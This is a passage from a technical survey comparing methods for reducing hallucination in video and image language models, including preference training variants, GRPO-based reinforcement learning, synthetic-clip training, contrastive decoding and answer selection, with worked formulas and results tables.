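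More cautious answers could still explain these results. AMBER, another image test, measures how many of a picture's objects a description covers, but Ko and colleagues report only its hallucination scores. Their results also show the risk of relying on one test. Ordinary DPO on pairs without captions reduced the Object HalBench rate from 16.1 to 6.0 percent, but raised the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.5 to 39.9 percent.

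Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, do remove the image, in order to choose training pairs. They give each of a model's own answers a reward r_image, which is how much more likely the answer has become since the previous round of training, averaged over its tokens. They calculate r_text in the same way without the image, and score the answer as

r_image − 0.7 · max(0, r_text − r_image).

An answer with rewards of 0.20 with the image and 0.50 without it scores −0.01. An answer with rewards of 0.15 and 0.05 scores 0.15, so it would be chosen over the first even though its reward with the image is lower. The penalty applies only when the reward is higher without the image, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign of the language prior.

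Their training also teaches the model to assign the chosen answer a higher probability with the real image than with an altered one. Adding this comparison to ordinary DPO cut the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 30.7 to 10.4 percent. With the full method, the share was 11.3 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for the original model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Coverage of the objects in the picture rose slightly, from 50.1 to 51.1 percent. This is good evidence that training can reduce hallucination without making a model name fewer things, at least for objects in still images.

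### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. In the earlier example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 3, for a loss of 0.474. If they fall by 2 and 7 instead, the difference is still 5 and the loss is the same, but the chosen answer becomes about a seventh as likely as before training, rather than 7.4 times as likely.

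The probability that both answers lose must go to other answers. Suppose the chosen answer is "she leaves the dough on the table" and the rejected one is "she puts the bread in the oven". The model might now favor "she works with the dough", which is safe but vague, or "she puts it in the refrigerator", which is a new hallucination. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with DPO and tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Both fell, and more sharply than in Llama3-8B-Instruct, a text model trained the same way. They suggest that redundant video content makes the drop worse. That is only a guess, because they compared one model of each kind, and the two differ in other ways besides video input.

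Their method, LEANPO, replaces the DPO reward with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

r(y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x, v),

where |y| is the number of tokens. It has no reference model, and the average keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The chosen answers are the ones that the model writes with the reference answer as a hint. For the rejected answer, it responds to an altered video without the hint. LEANPO also treats some of the labels as only 90 percent certain, since a few of these pairs will be the wrong way round. Wang and colleagues report that the chosen answers' rewards were more stable during training. But the loss still compares two answers, so nothing in it guarantees that the chosen one won't become less likely.

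Several methods were run on the same model with 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Hound, and general accuracy was measured on Video-MME. The DREAM-1K score combines precision and recall.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Video-MME | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference | – | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| DPO | LLaVA-Hound's | LLaVA-Hound's | 41.4 | 19.0 |
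| DPO | Reference | LLaVA-Hound's | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| DPO | LEANPO's | LEANPO's | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| LEANPO | LEANPO's | LEANPO's | 43.6 | 26.5 |

With LLaVA-Hound's pairs, DPO improved general accuracy by 2.6 points but made descriptions worse by 4.3. Testing only multiple-choice questions would have made this look like a success. The drop in description quality fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the same data harmed descriptions in other models.

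Likelihood displacement may not be the main reason, however. Ordinary DPO did almost as well as LEANPO on descriptions once it used LEANPO's pairs, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the data rather than the new reward. *SynPO* (2025), a study of detailed video captioning, attributes the problem to the DPO loss itself, which it says puts too much weight on the rejected answers. Both explanations could be true, since the choice of pairs also affects how far the probabilities move.

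LEANPO's separate scores for precision and recall are the best evidence on video that preference training can improve grounding without adding caution. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video's descriptions, precision rose from 31.1 to 34.6 percent and recall from 18.6 to 21.5 percent. In those of LLaVA-Video, a stronger model, precision barely changed, from 33.6 to 33.5 percent, while recall rose from 29.9 to 32.4 percent. Neither model's descriptions left more out after training, but only the weaker model's became more accurate. The method also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Video-MME score from 58.9 to 61.7 percent, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that model's descriptions.

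Another remedy is to penalize any fall in the chosen answer directly. Li and colleagues add the term

L_anchor = −log σ( βΔ_w − δ ),

where δ is the smallest gain they want the chosen answer to make. With δ at 0 and β at 0.1, this term is 0.598 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2, and 0.798 if it falls by 2. It therefore separates two cases that DPO scores as equal. In their image experiments, leaving it out pushed general ability below that of the original model.

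### Pairs that are too easy

A model can also learn too much from obvious differences between answers. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DA-DPO*, mainly on still images, using 180,000 pairs in which the rejected answers came from weakening the image or inserting errors. They found that DPO quickly widened the gap between answers that were easy to tell apart but made less progress on subtle pairs, and that the model's general ability declined.

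Their remedy gives each pair its own β. To estimate how easy a pair is, they measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, according to CLIP, and how much more probable it is according to an existing vision-and-language model. They combine the two measures into a number between 0 and 1, add 1, and multiply β by the result. The easiest pairs get almost twice the usual β, so their loss becomes low after about half the usual change in probabilities, and these pairs soon stop influencing training.

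The table shows results for two models on still images. The AMBER columns give the share of descriptions with a hallucination and the share of objects covered. GQA and SeedBench test general understanding of images.

| Model | Training | AMBER hallucination (lower is better) | AMBER coverage | GQA | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
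| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 70.4% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 75.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 75.6% |

Weighting the pairs by difficulty recovered most of the general ability that both models had lost with DPO. The largest loss, nearly 17 points on GQA, comes from a DPO model that another group trained, so other differences in training may have contributed. Deleting the easiest 10, 25 or 50 percent of the pairs worked less well. LLaVA-1.5 then scored between 53.3 and 56.3 percent on GQA, and its SeedBench score fell to about 50 percent.

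Coverage, the share of objects in a picture that the model names, rose for LLaVA-1.5 after either kind of training. It fell for LLaVA-OneVision, which also takes video, and fell most with DA-DPO, the method that reduced that model's hallucinations most. With DA-DPO, its general scores were almost back to normal. Someone who checked only general accuracy and hallucination rate would have seen an improvement with almost no drawback, and missed the 10.7-point drop in coverage.

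The evidence that easy pairs are to blame is mixed. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on each quarter of the data separately. When they sorted the data by CLIP, training on the easiest quarter barely reduced the Object HalBench rate (from 54.7 to 52.7 percent), while training on the hardest reduced it to 41.3 percent. They found no clear trend when they sorted by the other model's probabilities.

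### Measurements that would separate the two

For descriptions, the most useful comparison is precision at equal recall. Suppose a video has 25 things worth mentioning. The original model makes 20 claims, of which 14 are true and all about different things. After training, it makes 12 claims, of which 11 are true. Precision rises from 70 to 92 percent, but recall falls from 56 to 44 percent.

To find out how much of the gain comes from caution, a researcher could remove the original model's least certain claims, one at a time, until 11 true ones remain. If 12 claims are left, the original could have matched the trained model by saying less. If 15 are left, the trained model makes as many true claims with only one false claim instead of four, which caution alone can't produce. Annotators should check the claims against the video rather than a reference caption.

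The other checks need little extra work, because researchers can run them on the same models before and after training:

| Measurement | Result if grounding improved | Result if the model took a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on yes questions plus accuracy on no questions | The sum rises | One rises and the other falls by about as much |
| Score with the right video, minus score with an unrelated one | The gap grows | Both scores rise together |
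| Probability of chosen answers for new videos | It rises or holds steady | It falls, but less than that of rejected answers |

Answers given with an unrelated video are scored against the answer key for the original video, so a model that uses the footage should do badly. The probability check is the weakest of the three because a model can shift to an equally true answer in different words, so a drop in probability is a reason to read the model's new answers.

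## Would other training or decoding methods do as well?

Preference training is worth using only if it does better than the alternatives from the same starting model. The main alternatives are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and decoding methods, which change how a model generates its answers without changing its weights. Several studies compare some of these on the same model and tests but leave out DPO, so we can judge whether it does better mostly by comparing results from different papers.

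### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for questions with an answer key. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r_i, such as 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program compares each answer with its group by calculating an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
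4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A limit on each step and a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model keep the changes small.

Suppose the question is what happens to the dough at the end of the kneading clip. The correct answer is that it stays on the table, and two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

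DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO trains on answers that the current model has just written. GRPO needs no judge model if a program can check the answers. A program can't easily check a long description, so most of the training uses questions with short answers. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not the token is part of an error.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore provides no training signal against errors the model makes consistently, and LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs have the same limitation.

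### Imitation as a control

*DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a collection of questions about images and videos. DAPO and PAPO are existing variants of GRPO, and DEEPO is the paper's own method. VideoMMMU, which tests what a model can learn from instructional videos, serves here as a measure of general accuracy.

| Training | VideoHallucer | VideoMMMU |
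|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 ± 1.1 | 43.9 ± 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.3 ± 0.9 | 45.8 ± 1.0 |
| GRPO | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 44.7 ± 1.3 |
| DAPO | 55.1 ± 1.0 | 48.7 ± 1.1 |
| PAPO | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.0 |
| DEEPO | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.9 |

The spreads are standard deviations over four training runs, except in the first row, where they come from resampling the test questions. GRPO did not change the VideoHallucer score, while supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method in the table, raised it by 3.1 points.

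DEEPO makes two changes to GRPO. The first gives the model a hint on hard questions. If the model's eight answers to a question differ a lot in meaning, as measured by semantic entropy, it writes a ninth answer that starts with part of a machine-written solution, cut off before the conclusion. If the ninth answer is right and the other eight are wrong, those eight get an advantage of −0.35 instead of 0. Hints produced at least one right answer in 60 percent of the groups that had been entirely wrong. The model is also trained, with a small weight, to imitate the hint text.

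The second change concerns tokens of which the model is already sure. If π(y) is the probability of token y at some point in the answer, the expected squared size of the update to the model's output scores is proportional to

τ = 1 − Σ_y π(y)².

This is 0.5 when the model is evenly split between two tokens, but only about 0.02 when it gives one token 99 percent, so a confident error gets little correction. DEEPO multiplies the advantage by 1/(τ + 0.05) in wrong answers and by τ in right ones, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. When annotators marked the hallucinations in 600 failed answers, the updates were only 1.15 to 1.25 times as strong on those words as on the rest, so the method doesn't single out the false words.

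DEEPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning on VideoHallucer depends on its settings. When Zhuang and colleagues tried seven other settings for the number of answers and the threshold for a hint, DEEPO scored between 54.2 and 55.8, about the same as fine-tuning. The improvement on VideoMMMU held up better, with scores between 49.3 and 53.5. DEEPO adds 18 percent overhead to each training step compared with GRPO. It also still has the blind spot, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets no hint.

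This comparison does not include a DPO run. In the LEANPO experiments, fine-tuning gave better descriptions than DPO with LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs, but worse descriptions than DPO with LEANPO's pairs.

### Footage that defies expectation

Most footage matches what a model would predict from text alone, so the model can often get a reward without using the video. Training on clips of unlikely or impossible events makes this harder.

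For *VideoHallu* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues had five experts write 141 prompts meant to make video generators such as Sora and Veo 2 break the rules of physics or common sense. The dataset pairs the 987 resulting clips with more than 3,000 questions. In one clip, a watermelon explodes when someone shoots it and then becomes whole again. (Huang and colleagues' survey omits the explosion and says the melon stays whole.) None of the 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, answered more than 51.4 percent of the questions correctly.

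They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on different data, using the similarity between an answer and the reference answer as the reward:

| Training questions | Score on VideoHallu |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 3,000 about ordinary videos | 51.5% |
| 1,000 about real-world physics | 52.2% |
| 800 about synthetic clips | 53.4% |
| Ordinary videos, then synthetic clips | 52.1% |
| Physics, then synthetic clips | 54.2% |

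The largest gain is 3.2 points, or about 78 more correct answers out of 2,433. The 800 synthetic examples helped more than 3,000 ordinary ones, so the choice of footage evidently mattered. But Li, Wu and colleagues report no supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. They also don't report the trained models' scores on ordinary footage, where a model trained to detect impossible events might start reporting them when there are none.

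*Taming Hallucinations* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) guards against that by pairing each altered clip with its original. Software edits a real video, for instance by making an object vanish halfway through, and a language model writes questions from a record of the edit. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained answers the same question about both clips, and the right answer is different for each. The paper's test has 600 such pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both clips.

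The pairs matter because a model trained on only altered clips probably learns to report something strange every time. Its score on this test fell from 52.8 to 13.1 percent. But its EventHallusion score rose from 33.5 to 57.5 percent, more than with paired clips (49.0 percent), perhaps because a bias toward answering no can raise scores on that test.

The full training has two stages, fine-tuning on 104,000 questions and then reinforcement learning on 20,000 clip pairs. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average size of the advantages in a group of answers is 2√(R(1 − R)), where R is the share of right answers. If 90 percent of the answers about the original clip are right and 50 percent of those about the altered clip are right, the average is 0.6 for the original and 1.0 for the altered clip. The method rescales both to 0.8 so that the two clips influence training equally.

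The table shows accuracy before training, after fine-tuning and after both stages. The last column averages four general tests.

| Qwen2.5-VL size | EventHallusion | Paired clips | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.5 → 57.8 → 61.3 | 52.8 → 58.7 → 76.8 | 53.1 → 54.8 → 55.7 |
| 32 billion | 34.0 → 55.6 → 58.8 | 51.2 → 60.0 → 60.8 | 54.8 → 55.9 → 56.4 |
| 72 billion | 54.6 → 64.6 → 65.4 | 58.9 → 68.3 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 59.1 → 59.5 |

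General accuracy rose for models of every size. On EventHallusion, an outside test, imitation training alone produced 24.3 points of the smallest model's 27.8-point gain. Reinforcement learning helped most on the paired clips, which have the same format as its training questions. It added little to the larger models, but they were trained for only 60 and 20 steps, compared with 600 for the smallest.

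The choice of algorithm made less difference. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, ordinary GRPO reached 74.6 percent on the paired clips, only 2.2 points below the rescaled version. GRPO did not improve VideoHallucer scores in the DEEPO comparison and barely improved VideoHallu scores with ordinary videos, so the footage and questions probably matter more than how the advantages are calculated.

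### Scoring a description piece by piece

Checkable questions don't train a model directly to write descriptions. Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Grounded*, reward the description itself. A parser splits it and a reference caption into objects, attributes, relations and events, keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. For each of the first three types, the score is

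q = 2m / (n_description + n_reference),

where m is the number of matching items (near matches count in part) and each n is a total. If the description has eight items, the reference has five and four match, q is 8/13, or 0.62. Dropping the four unmatched items would raise it to 8/9, or 0.89, even if they were true details that the annotator had left out. This part of the reward therefore has the same weakness as ARGUS.

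Two more rewards come from yes-or-no questions that the model in training answers from the video. One set is about the order and repetition of events, and the other is about the facts behind a statement, such as whether an object exists and what color it is. Wrong statements in the model's description become questions whose correct answer is no. This method avoids penalizing true but unmentioned details, but it measures how well the model checks claims more directly than how well it writes.

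Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,891 captions and then trained it with these rewards for 300 steps. With eight frames per video, the model's score rose from 55.7 to 56.8 percent on VideoHallucer and from 66.8 to 73.4 percent on EventHallusion. Its score on Video-MME, which measures general accuracy, rose from 56.7 to 57.4 percent. In their chart, fine-tuning alone did less well.

Better perception probably explains only part of the EventHallusion gain. A version trained with rewards on just 189 captions scored 72.1 percent, and a model is unlikely to learn much about video from so few. On a separate test of free-form captions, accuracy rose only from 43.97 to 44.82 percent.

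Simply giving the untrained model more frames worked about as well as training it. With 32 frames instead of eight, its VideoHallucer score rose to 60.3 percent, its EventHallusion score rose to 72.9 percent, and its Video-MME score rose by 7.5 points. However, the model then has to process four times as many frames for every question, whereas training adds no computation per answer. The two methods can also be combined. The trained model scored 67.2 percent on VideoHallucer with 32 frames, although its lead over the untrained model shrank to 0.9 points when both received 64.

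### Subtracting what a degraded video predicts

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the language prior while the model writes. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real video v and once with a degraded version v′. If ℓ is the raw score, a common way to combine the two is

s(y) = (1 + α) ℓ(y | v) − α ℓ(y | v′).

Suppose the model is about to write where the dough ends up. With the real clip, "oven" scores 3.0 and "table" 2.8. With the degraded clip, "oven" still scores 3.0, because that guess came from the prior, and "table" drops to 1.8. With α at 1, the combined scores are 3.0 for "oven" and 3.8 for "table", so the model correctly writes "table".

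As with preference training on altered videos, this works only if the degradation removes the evidence for the right word. Otherwise the subtraction doesn't favor the right word, and a wrong one could end up with a higher score.

Temporal contrastive decoding (TCD) disrupts the timeline of the video. *SEASON* (2025) instead makes the frames resemble one another, which hides the order of events. It also uses differences in attention to estimate how likely each token is to be a hallucination. Quan and colleagues tested both alongside their own training. General accuracy is the average score on Video-MME and MVBench, another broad test.

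| Base model | Method | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 46.4% | 60.2% | 52.5% |
| | TCD | 48.1% | 68.5% | 52.4% |
| | SEASON | 49.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| | Structured rewards | 48.5% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 53.1% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| | TCD | 52.8% | 64.8% | 54.8% |
| | SEASON | 54.8% | 66.0% | 56.4% |
| | Structured rewards | 54.8% | 65.8% | 56.7% |
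| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 55.7% | 66.8% | 61.3% |
| | SEASON | 53.3% | 71.6% | 61.2% |
| | Structured rewards | 56.8% | 73.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 62.0% | 77.0% | 64.8% |
| | SEASON | 55.1% | 71.6% | 65.3% |
| | Structured rewards | 62.5% | 78.0% | 65.1% |

On the two older models, SEASON does as well as the structured rewards or better, without any training. On Qwen3-VL-32B, it worsens both hallucination scores, lowering them by more than five points, while the structured rewards raise them by a point or less. Quan and colleagues did their own SEASON runs on the Qwen3 models and kept the main settings the same throughout, so more tuning might reduce the drop.

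These results make the trade-off described in Huang and colleagues' survey less clear-cut. The survey reports that training brings gains of up to 30 to 36 points, while decoding methods bring smaller gains but use fewer resources. The largest gain, VistaDPO's 36.5 points, was on Video-LLaVA, a much weaker model than those in the table.

Results for LLaVA-OneVision on VideoHallucer allow a closer comparison with DPO, because the base model and test are the same. PaMi-VDPO gained 5.3 points and ordinary DPO on LLaVA-Hound's data gained 1.8, compared with 1.7 for TCD, 2.1 for the structured rewards and 2.9 for SEASON. However, different groups ran the tests, and their starting scores were 48.5 and 46.4 percent. The gains suggest that well-designed preference training can do better than decoding, and that ordinary DPO may not.

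Even that limited comparison isn't possible with the EventHallusion scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts at 63.3 percent in this table but at 33.5 percent in *Taming Hallucinations*, where it reached 61.3 percent after training. The papers must have run or scored the test differently.

Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation, because the model processes both the original video and a degraded version, and scores every token twice. STEAR, one of the methods collected in *New Papers (Pending Classification)* (2026), encodes the video only once and makes the degraded version inside the model.

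### Choosing among several answers

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSight*, sample ten answers and keep the one for which the model's attention was most evenly spread over the video. If a_t is the share of attention that frame t receives, and b_k the share that goes to segment k, the score is

S = −Σ_t a_t log a_t − Σ_k b_k log b_k.

With four frames, the first sum is 1.39 if attention is even and 0.17 if one frame gets 97 percent. This is close to the anchor-frame idea that a model errs when one frame dominates. Questions about a single moment are an exception, because a good answer should depend on a few frames. Yang, Tang and colleagues even treat attention to many segments as a warning sign in CH-Risk.

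To save time, the system scores each partial answer once attention to the video has faded, and finishes only the best one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scoring happens on average about a fifth of the way through an answer, so the system writes about 2.9 times as many tokens as for a single answer, instead of ten times as many. It also processes the video only once.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 32 frames. VCD is a contrastive method first developed for still images. Recall and precision come from VRIPT-HAL, which compares descriptions with human references.

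| Method | Recall | Precision | EventHallusion, yes or no | Video-MME | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 54.8% | 45.7% |
| VCD | 36.0% | 75.4% | 61.9% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| TCD | 33.4% | 76.2% | 61.4% | 54.7% | 44.7% |
| SmartSight | 38.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% | 56.2% | 47.6% |

SmartSight improved general accuracy, which the contrastive methods didn't. But it made the model's descriptions slightly less precise, as it did with the other two models in the main comparison. Sun and colleagues still report less hallucination because they combine precision and recall into one score, which rose from 47.9 to 50.0. The descriptions left out less, but the share of false content didn't fall. TCD instead gained precision by covering less.

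Much of the gain from choosing among the samples only offsets the loss from sampling. An answer picked at random from the ten had a combined score of 41.2, compared with 47.9 when the model always writes its most likely next token. The net gain was therefore 2.1 points, and only 0.3 with the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model.
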